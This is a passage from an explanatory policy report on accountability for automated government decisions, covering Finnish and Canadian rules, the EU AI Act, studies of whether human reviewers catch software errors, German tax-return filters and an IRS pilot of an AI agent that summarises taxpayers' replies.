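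A second statute, the Act on Information Management in Public Administration, governs how an agency introduces the system. The agency must document the rules, test the process, state who is responsible for it, and monitor the results for errors. It must also make a written deployment decision before using the system. Finland's Legal Register Centre makes a separate decision for each type of matter it automates, explaining the grounds for using automation and the laws that apply. Cases that do not meet the conditions for automation go to a human. People are told when their case was decided automatically, and they can ask for an administrative review of a refusal.

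These rules would have helped in the invented case of Mrs Dunne, whose back pay pushed her thirteen-week average above the income limit. Someone would have had to consider whether "income" could be calculated without looking at individual circumstances, and might have sent claims with irregular pay to an officer. Even if nobody thought of back pay, Mrs Dunne could at least trace the average to a documented rule and the people responsible for it. The deployment decision would not have made the rule correct. Robodebt's officials also completed a form about the scheme's legality, but did so incorrectly.

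The requirement for human-written rules largely excludes machine learning from final decisions, because a model whose criteria are derived from thousands of past refusals has no rules that an official wrote and can defend. A fixed formula is harder to classify if its weights came from data but an official adopted it as a rule. Australia's aged care equations might be an example.

The exclusion is also limited in scope. According to a presentation by Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, the bill covered only rule-based automation and fully automated decisions. An agency can therefore use a learning model to summarise a file or recommend an answer without a deployment decision, as long as an official decides the case. Under these rules, the Dutch model that picked out benefit claims for officials to check could also have been used without a deployment decision.

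### What Canada requires at each level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes administrative decisions about clients or supports those decisions by making related assessments. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program is normally responsible for compliance. Before the system goes into use, that official must complete a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

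The score places the system at one of four levels. The 2023 version of the Directive set these requirements:

| Level | Who must approve the system | Human involvement in each decision | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | No approval required | None required | None |
| II: moderate impact | No approval required | None required | At least one expert |
| III: high impact | The deputy head, who runs the department | Required at set points, and a human makes the final decision | At least one expert |
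| IV: very high impact | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Same as level III | At least two experts |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting the experts. The explanation owed to the public also varies by level. At level I, the department publishes a general account of how the system reaches common results. At levels III and IV, anyone refused a benefit must receive a meaningful explanation with the refusal.

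Departments must document the decisions of every system, whatever its level, and keep the data traceable. If a vendor owns the software, the department must keep every released version and the right to test it for an audit or court case. An investigator could then examine the version that produced a disputed decision.

The government revised the Directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada. The four levels remain, but departments must now approve their updated assessments as well as review them.

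The questionnaire also changed. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), respondents must name the responsible assistant deputy minister and identify who developed the system and who configured it. They must also state whether the system's log, or audit trail, can be used to trace "the chain of legislative authority" for a decision, and whether it identifies the authorised decision-maker. Answers to these questions would have helped the plaintiffs in Michigan, who needed years of litigation to learn who had written and approved the rules.

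The 2025 text, however, drops an earlier version's question on whether staff could override the system. It keeps the separate question on whether they log overrides, although a department can log overrides only if its software allows them.

### Scoring a rent supplement

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to reduce risk. Each answer earns points. Suppose a department wants software to decide who receives a monthly rent supplement, and its answers earn the following risk scores:

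| Area | Maximum | Rent supplement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 22 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **169** | **92** |

The total is 54 per cent of the maximum. Level III covers scores from 51 to 75 per cent, so the supplement is a level III system. The deputy head must approve it, and an official must make each final decision.

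A high mitigation score can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the system's risk score. With 62 mitigation points, the supplement's score falls from 92 to 78.2, or 46 per cent of the maximum, which makes the system level II. The deputy head's approval is then no longer necessary, and the software may refuse applicants without an official looking at their cases.

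A department that has tested its data and consulted the people affected has probably reduced the risk, so some credit is reasonable. But the deduction can remove the official from the process even though a wrong refusal would harm the applicant just as much. The department could also reach 62 points without a log showing who the authorised decision-maker is, because it can miss 15 points and still qualify.

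Under another instruction, respondents who do not know the answer to a question select the option with the lowest score. On risk questions this can favour the department, since a department that knows less about its system can receive a lower impact level. The rule is cautious on mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm.

According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), Secretariat officials set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. The Forum warned that scores of this kind may not measure what people want them to.

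### A level I system in practice

Much depended on the person filling in the form in one real assessment. Canada's employment department wanted a machine-learning model to help with about 300,000 recalculations of unemployment benefits a year. The model would predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program could then close the cases where no change was predicted, and officers would check a random sample of them.

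Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the questionnaire, gave the model 30 points and put it at level I. The model therefore needed no expert review, notice to claimants or approval to operate. The respondent, a senior economic analyst, answered that the claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that there would be little or no effect on their economic interests.

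The same document gives reasons to doubt this. The department wrote that the model was 90 per cent accurate in identifying unchanged benefits, and that the worst case would be to overlook someone owed a higher benefit. If the figure means that one in ten cases labelled "no change" was labelled wrongly, the person in that case could have been underpaid. Officers would recalculate the benefit if the person asked, but someone who did not know about the model would have little reason to ask.

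The department also described the model as partial automation that would support an officer, although it planned to let the program close cases based on the prediction. The log would record every recommendation, the software version and any overrides. The log would also identify the authority named in legislation, but not who the authorised decision-makers were. The system could not produce reasons for its output.

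The published form made all of these weaknesses visible, an advantage over the Dutch risk model or MiDAS. But publication did not change the score, and at level I no expert had to review the department's answers before the model was used.

### Whether departments comply

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of AI systems in federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries from 42 institutions and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. In their view, the register offers "visibility without contestability". Entries tended to describe technical functions but omit the discretion and training of the staff who used the systems. The fields they list include the developer and the vendor, but not an official who answers for the system.

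Das and colleagues studied the register's descriptions and did not audit the systems, so their findings do not show how many departments broke the Directive. Comparing the 409 entries with the number of published assessments would not show this either, because many systems on the register do not affect decisions about clients and need no assessment. The description "internal" is a poor guide to whether a system affects those decisions, because software that only employees use can still influence what they decide.

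The Secretariat oversees compliance, but it depends heavily on what departments report. Its autumn 2024 *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that each assistant deputy minister approve a compliance summary and send it to the Secretariat. The proposal suggests that the published assessments had not given the Secretariat enough information to check compliance.

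The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, a large agency that collects federal taxes, from the directive. In Finland, by contrast, automated tax decisions were a main reason for the legislation.

### Two places to put responsibility

Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI tool that summarises medical and service records for staff who decide disability claims. The department states that employees always review the information and make the final decision. It published an assessment of the tool in February 2026. A Finnish agency would not need a deployment decision for the same tool, because an official decides each claim. But a summary that left out an important injury could lead that official to refuse a valid claim, and the official's name would be on the refusal.

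The most serious weakness in the Finnish approach is that it controls the cases no official examines and assumes that an official who does examine a case is in charge of it. Several of the officials in earlier cases had little control over what they signed. Finland's defenders can reply that ordinary law already makes officials responsible for a decision they examine, and that a rule covering every search tool and spreadsheet would create a lot of paperwork. That reply is fair for spreadsheets but less so for software that recommends a result.

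Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki made a different criticism after reading all the statements that organisations and others submitted while the government drafted the law. They argued that the reform overlooked ordinary citizens and turned them into quality controllers, according to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, a republished university press release. A person who receives a wrong automated decision has to notice the mistake and ask for a review. The duty to monitor errors partly addresses this criticism, since the agency must look for problems even if nobody complains. Koulu and Esko studied how the law was made, so their research cannot show how well the monitoring has worked.

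The Canadian approach is open to criticism because a department scores its own system, and a low score removes most of the checks on it. The Directive is also weaker than a statute. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments and officials who ignore it, but an applicant may not be able to enforce it in court. But the Directive covers machine learning and decision support, and the government revised it in 2021, 2023 and 2025 without waiting for parliament.

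Software can settle part of a case even when a human must make the final decision. When someone applies to extend a Canadian work permit, a tool can find that a routine applicant is eligible. An officer then checks whether the person is still admissible to the country and makes the final decision, according to the immigration department's web page *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*. Applications that the tool does not approve go to an officer, who considers eligibility before any refusal on that ground. But if the tool wrongly found someone eligible, the officer's name would be on a decision whose main finding came from software.

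Finland's approval rules make it clearer who set the rule a program applies, because an agency must document that rule and the people responsible before the program uses it. Canada's 2025 questionnaire covers more of the chain, from the vendor to the authorised decision-maker, but a department can answer "no" to some of the most important questions and still proceed. It seems feasible to combine the scope of Canada's questionnaire with a Finnish-style written decision for every system that can lead to a refusal.

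### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

Finnish agencies will also have to follow the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits and services, with exceptions for some preparatory tasks. Programs that only carry out rules written by people are generally not AI under the Act. This limits the Act's overlap with Finland's statutes, which govern systems that decide cases alone by fixed rules. The Act can apply to a learning model that advises an official.

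High-risk systems must record events automatically while they operate. Public bodies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for many of the cases described here. Robodebt ran for four years, and MiDAS was used to accuse people over benefits they had received up to six years earlier.

The Act also requires a public body to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must be designed so that they can understand its limits, watch for their tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. An official who had to accept the calculated level, as an Australian aged care delegate does, would not have the power to disregard or reverse it.

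An agency could meet the EU AI Act's logging rules without recording who approved a particular benefit decision. The Act explicitly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For benefit decisions, the approver's name would be on record only if national law required it or the agency chose to record it.

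These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2025) proposed a delay as part of a plan to reduce the regulatory burden on businesses and administrations. The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), adopted on 16 June 2026, moved the date for benefit systems and most other high-risk uses by public bodies to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market by then must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if their design changes significantly.

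## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Many rules for government software depend on a person checking the output. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels, and Medicare requires a clinician to confirm each WISeR refusal. These rules protect people only if reviewers notice mistakes and correct them.

Researchers describe two ways reviewers fail. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a system despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to ignore a system's useful advice, often after seeing it make a mistake.

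### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from an accident. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each child in a report from 1 to 20 on how likely the child was to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. The tool showed the highest score for each report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

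The county later discovered that the tool often retrieved a zero where the database held another value, which made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

Call workers investigated 66 per cent of all the reports that the tool flagged as needing approval to dismiss, but 57 per cent of those it had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the call workers had good reasons for departing from the score.

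The call workers had paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports overall both before and after it arrived, but the rate for reports in the highest-risk category rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The workers also had information that didn't depend on the tool. They heard the call and could open the county's records on the family, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The fault changed what the tool retrieved but not the records themselves, so a worker could still find a previous case that the tool had missed. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether people hired later would do as well.

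Workers still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly flagged, although some may have needed a visit for other reasons. The corrected scores also reflected some later changes to the records, such as who was thought to have harmed the child, so part of the match between these scores and workers' choices could be hindsight. The researchers expected these changes to matter less than the fault. Because they studied past decisions, they could not test whether the records, the experience or the time to use them had helped most.

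### Advice that fits what people already think

Experiments can vary such conditions, but the participants usually have less information than a real official. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher.

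In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

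In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither excessive trust in the algorithm nor a preference for advice that fitted the stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, that alertness could fade. Their comparison also measured only whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert, so it could miss people who trust both too much.

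According to *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers who tested a mock predictive policing system also followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. This tendency might lead officers to reject bad recommendations, but also good ones that contradict a prejudice.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested biased advice on a larger group of professionals in 2023 and published its full report in January 2025. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and they chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how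 much borrowed money to return.

In the study, 460 professionals chose among applicants without advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. These users still followed the model's advice as often as the other group followed the fair model's. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

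Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals agreed with each model's advice 55 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the advice and chose between two applicants at random would agree with it half the time. This helps explain why EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) described them as equally likely to follow either system. The professionals were no more suspicious of the biased model than of the other, although they did not trust either blindly.

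The participants may have had a financial reason, because they earned more if an applicant they chose performed well, and the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' checks (91 against 85 per cent). In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An official deciding a benefit claim should have different priorities.

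The professionals also had no independent information. The researchers had deliberately limited the models to characteristics that the professionals could see, so the professionals had no file to check for missing facts. This may explain much of the difference from Allegheny County, where a worker could look up the family's history.

### Language models and agents

In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Participants' choices reflected the bias in the advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The researchers based the bias on their 2024 study of three common AI systems, but because they simulated the recommendations, the experiment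 does not show how people respond to a chatbot that argues for its answer.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who relied on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. If the effect holds in government offices, an agency that tests its reviewers in the first month will overestimate how well they catch errors later.

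Summaries may be harder to check than scores. An official who doubts a score can look in the file, but a summary is supposed to save the official from reading the file. If the summary omits something important, the text may still look correct, and the official would have to read the original records to notice.

Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that when an AI agent carries out many steps, a reviewer at the end sees results already shaped by choices about goals and data. In Santoro's invented example, a city's management system gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. No single decision is clearly wrong, so someone approving them one at a time might find nothing to correct. Santoro proposes that governments set limits before deployment, including what a system may optimise and when it must stop for human review,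 and require vendors to meet them to win a contract. This argument about where to put controls has no experimental test behind it, but it fits the summary problem, since in both cases the reviewer sees too little of what came before.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has four steps:

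1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore creates a false sense of security and helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was meant to catch the mistake.

Most of the argument depends on whether people are poor overseers. Green cites London police officers who judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and training does not eliminate automation bias. Agencies also adopt algorithms because the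 algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions.

That last difficulty applies more to predictions than to facts. A call worker may be worse than a model at predicting whether a child will be removed from home, but can still see that the model has counted no earlier cases when the file lists three. A reviewer could have found the mistake in Mrs Dunne's average by checking her payslips. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors, though he thinks most of the evidence suggests that reviewers fail to catch them.

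Other critics of oversight draw a narrower conclusion. Walter (2023) argued that agencies should use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the EU AI Act require tests of human oversight. In earlier research by the same writers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when given an explanation of the algorithm.

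Green's main example of false security is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, it has the influence that worried the court. A judge could reply that the score can carry some weight without deciding the sentence, but that doesn't address the court's other concern, that the score might be inaccurate or biased.

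It is also difficult to know how often an oversight rule determines whether a government adopts a tool. Green shows that agencies and vendors point to human discretion when they defend their tools, but not how many of those tools governments would have rejected without that discretion.

He has more direct evidence on blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a clearly incorrect facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, which is an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Austria's employment service took credit for its model's precision but called it a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

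An oversight rule does not have to shift blame onto reviewers. Finland requires agencies to state who is responsible for an automated process before it starts, and McMahon refused to let the government attribute DOGE's choices to ChatGPT. Taking power away from reviewers does not protect them from blame. Officials in Australian aged care still blamed bad results on assessors' answers after removing the assessors' power to override the tool.

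Green would keep human reviewers but require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. He adds that some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even with perfect reviewers.

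His proposal would make the people who choose the system responsible, but elected bodies can also approve things they have not understood, as ministers did with Robodebt. Publishing the evidence beforehand might have exposed that scheme's flaws, if officials had described the method honestly.

### Four minutes a file

Even a capable reviewer needs time to catch errors. Suppose an AI tool recommends decisions in 400 files a day and four officials review them, 100 each. In a seven-hour day with no breaks or telephone calls, each official has 4.2 minutes per file. If recording an override takes 20 minutes, disagreeing once uses up the time for almost five files, which gives an official who is behind a strong reason to agree with the tool.

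If a careful check takes 15 minutes, the four officials can complete 112 files a day. The agency would need 15 officials to check all 400. With four, it must check every file quickly or choose some to check properly. Suppose 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, a quick check catches 30 per cent of errors and a careful one catches 80 per cent:

| Arrangement | Files reviewed | Errors in those files | Errors caught |
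|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four officials check every file quickly | 400 | 20 | 6 |
| Four officials check a random sample carefully | 112 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Four officials carefully check the files most likely to be wrong | 112 | 10 | 8 |
| Fifteen officials check every file carefully | 400 | 20 | 16 |

The third arrangement assumes that the agency can pick files containing half of the errors. It does best with four officials, but it needs a reliable way to choose files. The Dutch risk model shows that a program for selecting them can itself discriminate. A random sample catches fewer errors here, but it lets the agency estimate how many remain in the files nobody read. The agency could split its time between the two methods.

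The percentages in this example are invented, but an agency could measure its own. It could mix fictional files with known mistakes into the ordinary workload and count how many mistakes the officials find. It could repeat the test after several months, in case they have come to rely on the tool. It should also record which real files the officials checked carefully. If the four officials carefully check 112 files but sign all 400, the other 288 signatures are not evidence that anyone considered those cases.

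### Staff cuts at Agriculture and Veterans Affairs

Some US agencies already have too few people for the review they are expected to do. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026) that Rojas wanted AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, while the department monitored its networks continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for what happens.

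Rojas works in IT security, and his safeguards suit that work. Minimal privileges can keep an agent out of a database it does not need, but they would not catch a wrong refusal by an agent assessing claims, a job Rojas did not propose giving to agents. His point about resources still matters for benefit decisions, because a department that must review every case without enough staff will either develop a backlog or approve files that nobody has read properly.

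The dispute at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which decides veterans' disability claims, is about both staffing and the quality of the tools. In *Collins, Dems spar over whether VA needs key fixes or full overhaul*, Shane (2025) reported on a dispute in Congress over plans to cut tens of thousands of VA staff. In July 2026, VA officials said AI would not replace the people who process claims. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reported that Democrats remained worried about staffing and that Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported that claims-processing technology was producing incorrect information.

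Katz (2026, *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*) linked the VA’s push for speed to inaccurate decisions and long appeals. In November, employees said an automated tool meant to speed up reviews was making mistakes that could delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*).

The officials and the employees could both be right, because a person may decide every claim and still lack the time to find the tool's mistakes. The employees' accounts do not establish how often the tool is wrong, or how many errors come from the tool rather than from the pressure to clear the backlog. The VA could test this by giving claims with known correct outcomes to groups of processors, some with the tool and some without, and varying the time allowed for each file.

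## Tax scoring in Germany and the United States

Tax authorities receive far more returns than their staff can read, so they use software to decide where officials spend their time. In Germany, a filter picks out the returns that an official must examine, and a computer can assess the rest alone. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is testing an AI agent that would read a taxpayer's reply to a fraud inquiry and summarise it for an employee. The agent could therefore determine how much of a case the employee sees.

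### How Germany's filter sorts returns

German tax offices must investigate the facts of a case themselves, including facts that favour the taxpayer, according to a note by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). A reform that took effect on 1 January 2017 let software do part of this work. The rules appear in the *Fiscal Code of Germany*, the Federal Ministry of Finance's official translation of the statute as amended in July 2017.

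Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use "risk management systems" to judge whether a return needs further investigation. Section 155(4) lets them issue, correct or withdraw an assessment entirely by computer, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. This explicit permission avoids the question that divided the judges in *Pintarich*, which was whether a computer-generated letter counts as a decision if no official reached a conclusion. Germany had this legal basis almost three years before Finland's deputy ombudsman criticised the Finnish tax authority for lacking a precise one.

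The two sections attach five conditions:

- An official must examine whatever the filter flags.
- The system must also pick a sufficient number of returns at random for an official to examine in full.
- Officials must be able to select any other case for a full examination.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the filter achieves its aims.
- If a taxpayer writes in a field of the return provided for this purpose, an official must deal with what they wrote.

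Taxpayers often know what is unusual about their own affairs, so the free-text field is a simple safeguard. In the invented benefit claim, Mrs Dunne could have used one to explain that one week's pay included back pay. The field does not help people who have not noticed a mistake or do not know what it is for.

Random selection can reveal errors that the taxpayer has not noticed and the filter has not flagged. Suppose an office receives 100,000 returns and the filter flags 10,000. Officials then examine a random 900 of the other 90,000 and find that 18 assessments, or 2 per cent, would have been wrong. This suggests about 1,800 errors among the unflagged returns, though with a sample of this size the true number could plausibly be between about 1,000 and 2,600. If officials examined only flagged returns, they could count the filter's false alarms but could not estimate how many errors it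 missed.

The statute does not specify how many random checks are enough. The power to select other cases also depends on staffing, since officials need time to review returns that the computer would otherwise assess. The trade union ver.di complained that the reform avoided setting staffing levels, noting that the number of tax-fraud investigator posts had stayed at 2,987 nationwide since 1998 while their caseload grew.

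### The secrecy of the filter's rules

The Fiscal Code prohibits publishing details of the filters if this could endanger the equal and lawful application of tax law. For example, if taxpayers learned that the filter ignored work expenses below €1,000, some would claim €990.

For most taxes that Germany's states collect on behalf of the federal government, the states' highest tax authorities set the details in agreement with the federal finance ministry. A taxpayer can therefore find out which institutions chose the rules, but not what the rules are or which officials proposed them. Outsiders cannot easily check even what kind of software the offices use. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes machine-learning models that predict risks in tax returns, but the statute does not require any particular technique. A fixed threshold would raise different concerns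 about bias than a model trained on past cases, as the Dutch risk model showed.

Before the reform passed, Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for two German judges' associations, criticised the bill for combining secret filters with secret instructions on how to handle whole groups of cases. They argued that this gave the executive too many of the legislature's tasks and powers. Under an earlier law, the finance ministry could have set the filters' parameters by regulation. It drafted a regulation in 2011 but never issued one.

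Under the bill, tax offices were to consider economic efficiency. The federal commissioner for administrative efficiency asked the ministry to clarify this and other vague terms so that offices would apply them consistently, but the ministry did not adopt the proposal. An office that skips a check because it would cost more than it could recover may be following the law, but the taxpayer has no public standard for judging that choice.

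Secrecy matters less for an individual assessment than for the filter as a whole. A taxpayer can read the assessment, compare it with the return and object to it without knowing why the filter flagged a particular expense. But nobody outside the administration can tell whether the filter keeps selecting the same kinds of people. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the German system, describes the filter's purpose as finding risky cases to prevent tax evasion. A filter designed for that purpose could overlook people who have paid too much, even though the duty to investigate covers them too.

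Independent auditors could examine the rules in Germany's filters while those rules stay hidden from the public, much as regulators and courts can examine a credit agency's trade secrets after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The auditors could also publish the error rates from the random checks, since would-be evaders would learn little from them about individual thresholds.

### What the IRS is testing

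On 13 November 2026, Jim Clifford, the IRS's director of return integrity and compliance services, described the agency's pilot at a conference. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), the process begins with machine-learning models that look for anomalies in tax returns. The IRS sorts the flagged returns into what Clifford called "buckets" and compares them with other data to identify those with a high risk of identity theft or fraud.

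The new agent would work on the later stages, organising the correspondence and reading the pages the taxpayer sent. Clifford wanted it to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and hand the case to an employee when it was ready for a decision. He described this as clerical work and said "making judgments" would always be a human's responsibility.

Faster handling would help honest taxpayers waiting for the IRS to clear them. Putting letters in date order is clerical work, but summarising a reply involves more judgement, because whoever writes the summary has to decide which parts matter.

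The taxpayer's reply matters more if the earlier filters flag many innocent people. Clifford said the IRS was "99% accurate" in stopping attempted identity-theft refund fraud, but FedScoop does not explain what that figure measures. Suppose that 5,000 of a million returns are fraudulent and a filter classifies 99 per cent of both honest and fraudulent returns correctly. It flags 4,950 fraudulent returns and 9,950 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are innocent. If the IRS's figure instead measures only the share of fraud stopped, it does not show how many honest people the filters flag.

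### Three documents, two in the summary

Suppose the IRS holds Carla Reyes's $2,900 refund because the wages on her return are higher than the amount on file for her employer. She sends four pages. Page 1 is her wage statement, and page 2 is a bank letter confirming that the refund account is hers. Pages 3 and 4 are a letter from her employer explaining that it changed payroll companies in July and that the new company reported half of her wages under a different employer number.

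The employee learns from the agent's summary that Reyes supplied a wage statement and proof that she owns the account, and that the stated wages exceed the amount on file. The employee sees a discrepancy that Reyes apparently failed to explain, and keeps the hold in place. Reyes receives a notice that her reply did not resolve the problem.

Everything in the summary is true. *IRS Policy for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, prohibits employees from using AI output without "direct human review to confirm the veracity of the information". The employee could follow this rule by checking both documents in the summary against pages 1 and 2 and still not know about the employer's letter.

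The employee has the authority to release the refund and can disagree with the agent. Unlike an Australian aged care delegate, they do not have to accept a calculated result. But their decision rests on evidence that the agent selected. A language model can omit a document without anyone intending it, whereas an official deliberately removed averaging from the proposal that Robodebt's ministers approved.

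If Reyes complains, an investigator would need several records to find the omission:

| Record | What it would show in Reyes's case |
|---|---|
| The original pages, numbered on arrival | She sent four pages, including the employer's letter |
| The summary exactly as the employee saw it | It mentioned only two of her three documents |
| A link from each statement to its source page | No statement drew on pages 3 or 4 |
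| The model version and its instructions | Which other cases the same version handled, and what the IRS had told it to look for |
| The pages the employee opened | Whether the employee read the letter or relied on the summary |

People usually check what a summary contains by following the links from its statements to the source pages. To find what it leaves out, someone has to use the links to list the pages that no statement cites. Software could do this before the employee decides and warn that the summary doesn't cite pages 3 and 4. Sometimes the uncited pages would be blank or duplicates. The software would also miss an omission from a page that the summary cites for something else, such as a second paragraph in the bank letter. Neither the summary nor the links would show that the employer's letter existed if the mailroom never scanned it.

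As with DOGE's ChatGPT answers, nobody could reliably recreate the summary later, so the IRS would have to keep the summary as well as the model version. The IRS could also use random checks, as Germany does. An employee would read every page of a random sample of replies before seeing the summaries, then note anything important that the agent had left out. This would show how often the agent makes such omissions, including when the taxpayer never complains.

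*The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (Contestability, 2026), by the researcher Kerry Thornhill, uses a similar example and lists what FedScoop's report on the pilot leaves unknown. The report does not say whether employees would receive the original pages, whether the IRS keeps the summaries and records the tool's version, or whether it tells taxpayers about the tool. It is also unclear whether the agent has handled any real taxpayer's case. FedScoop does not name a vendor or the official who approved the pilot, and Clifford gave no date for wider use.

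### Which of these records the rules protect

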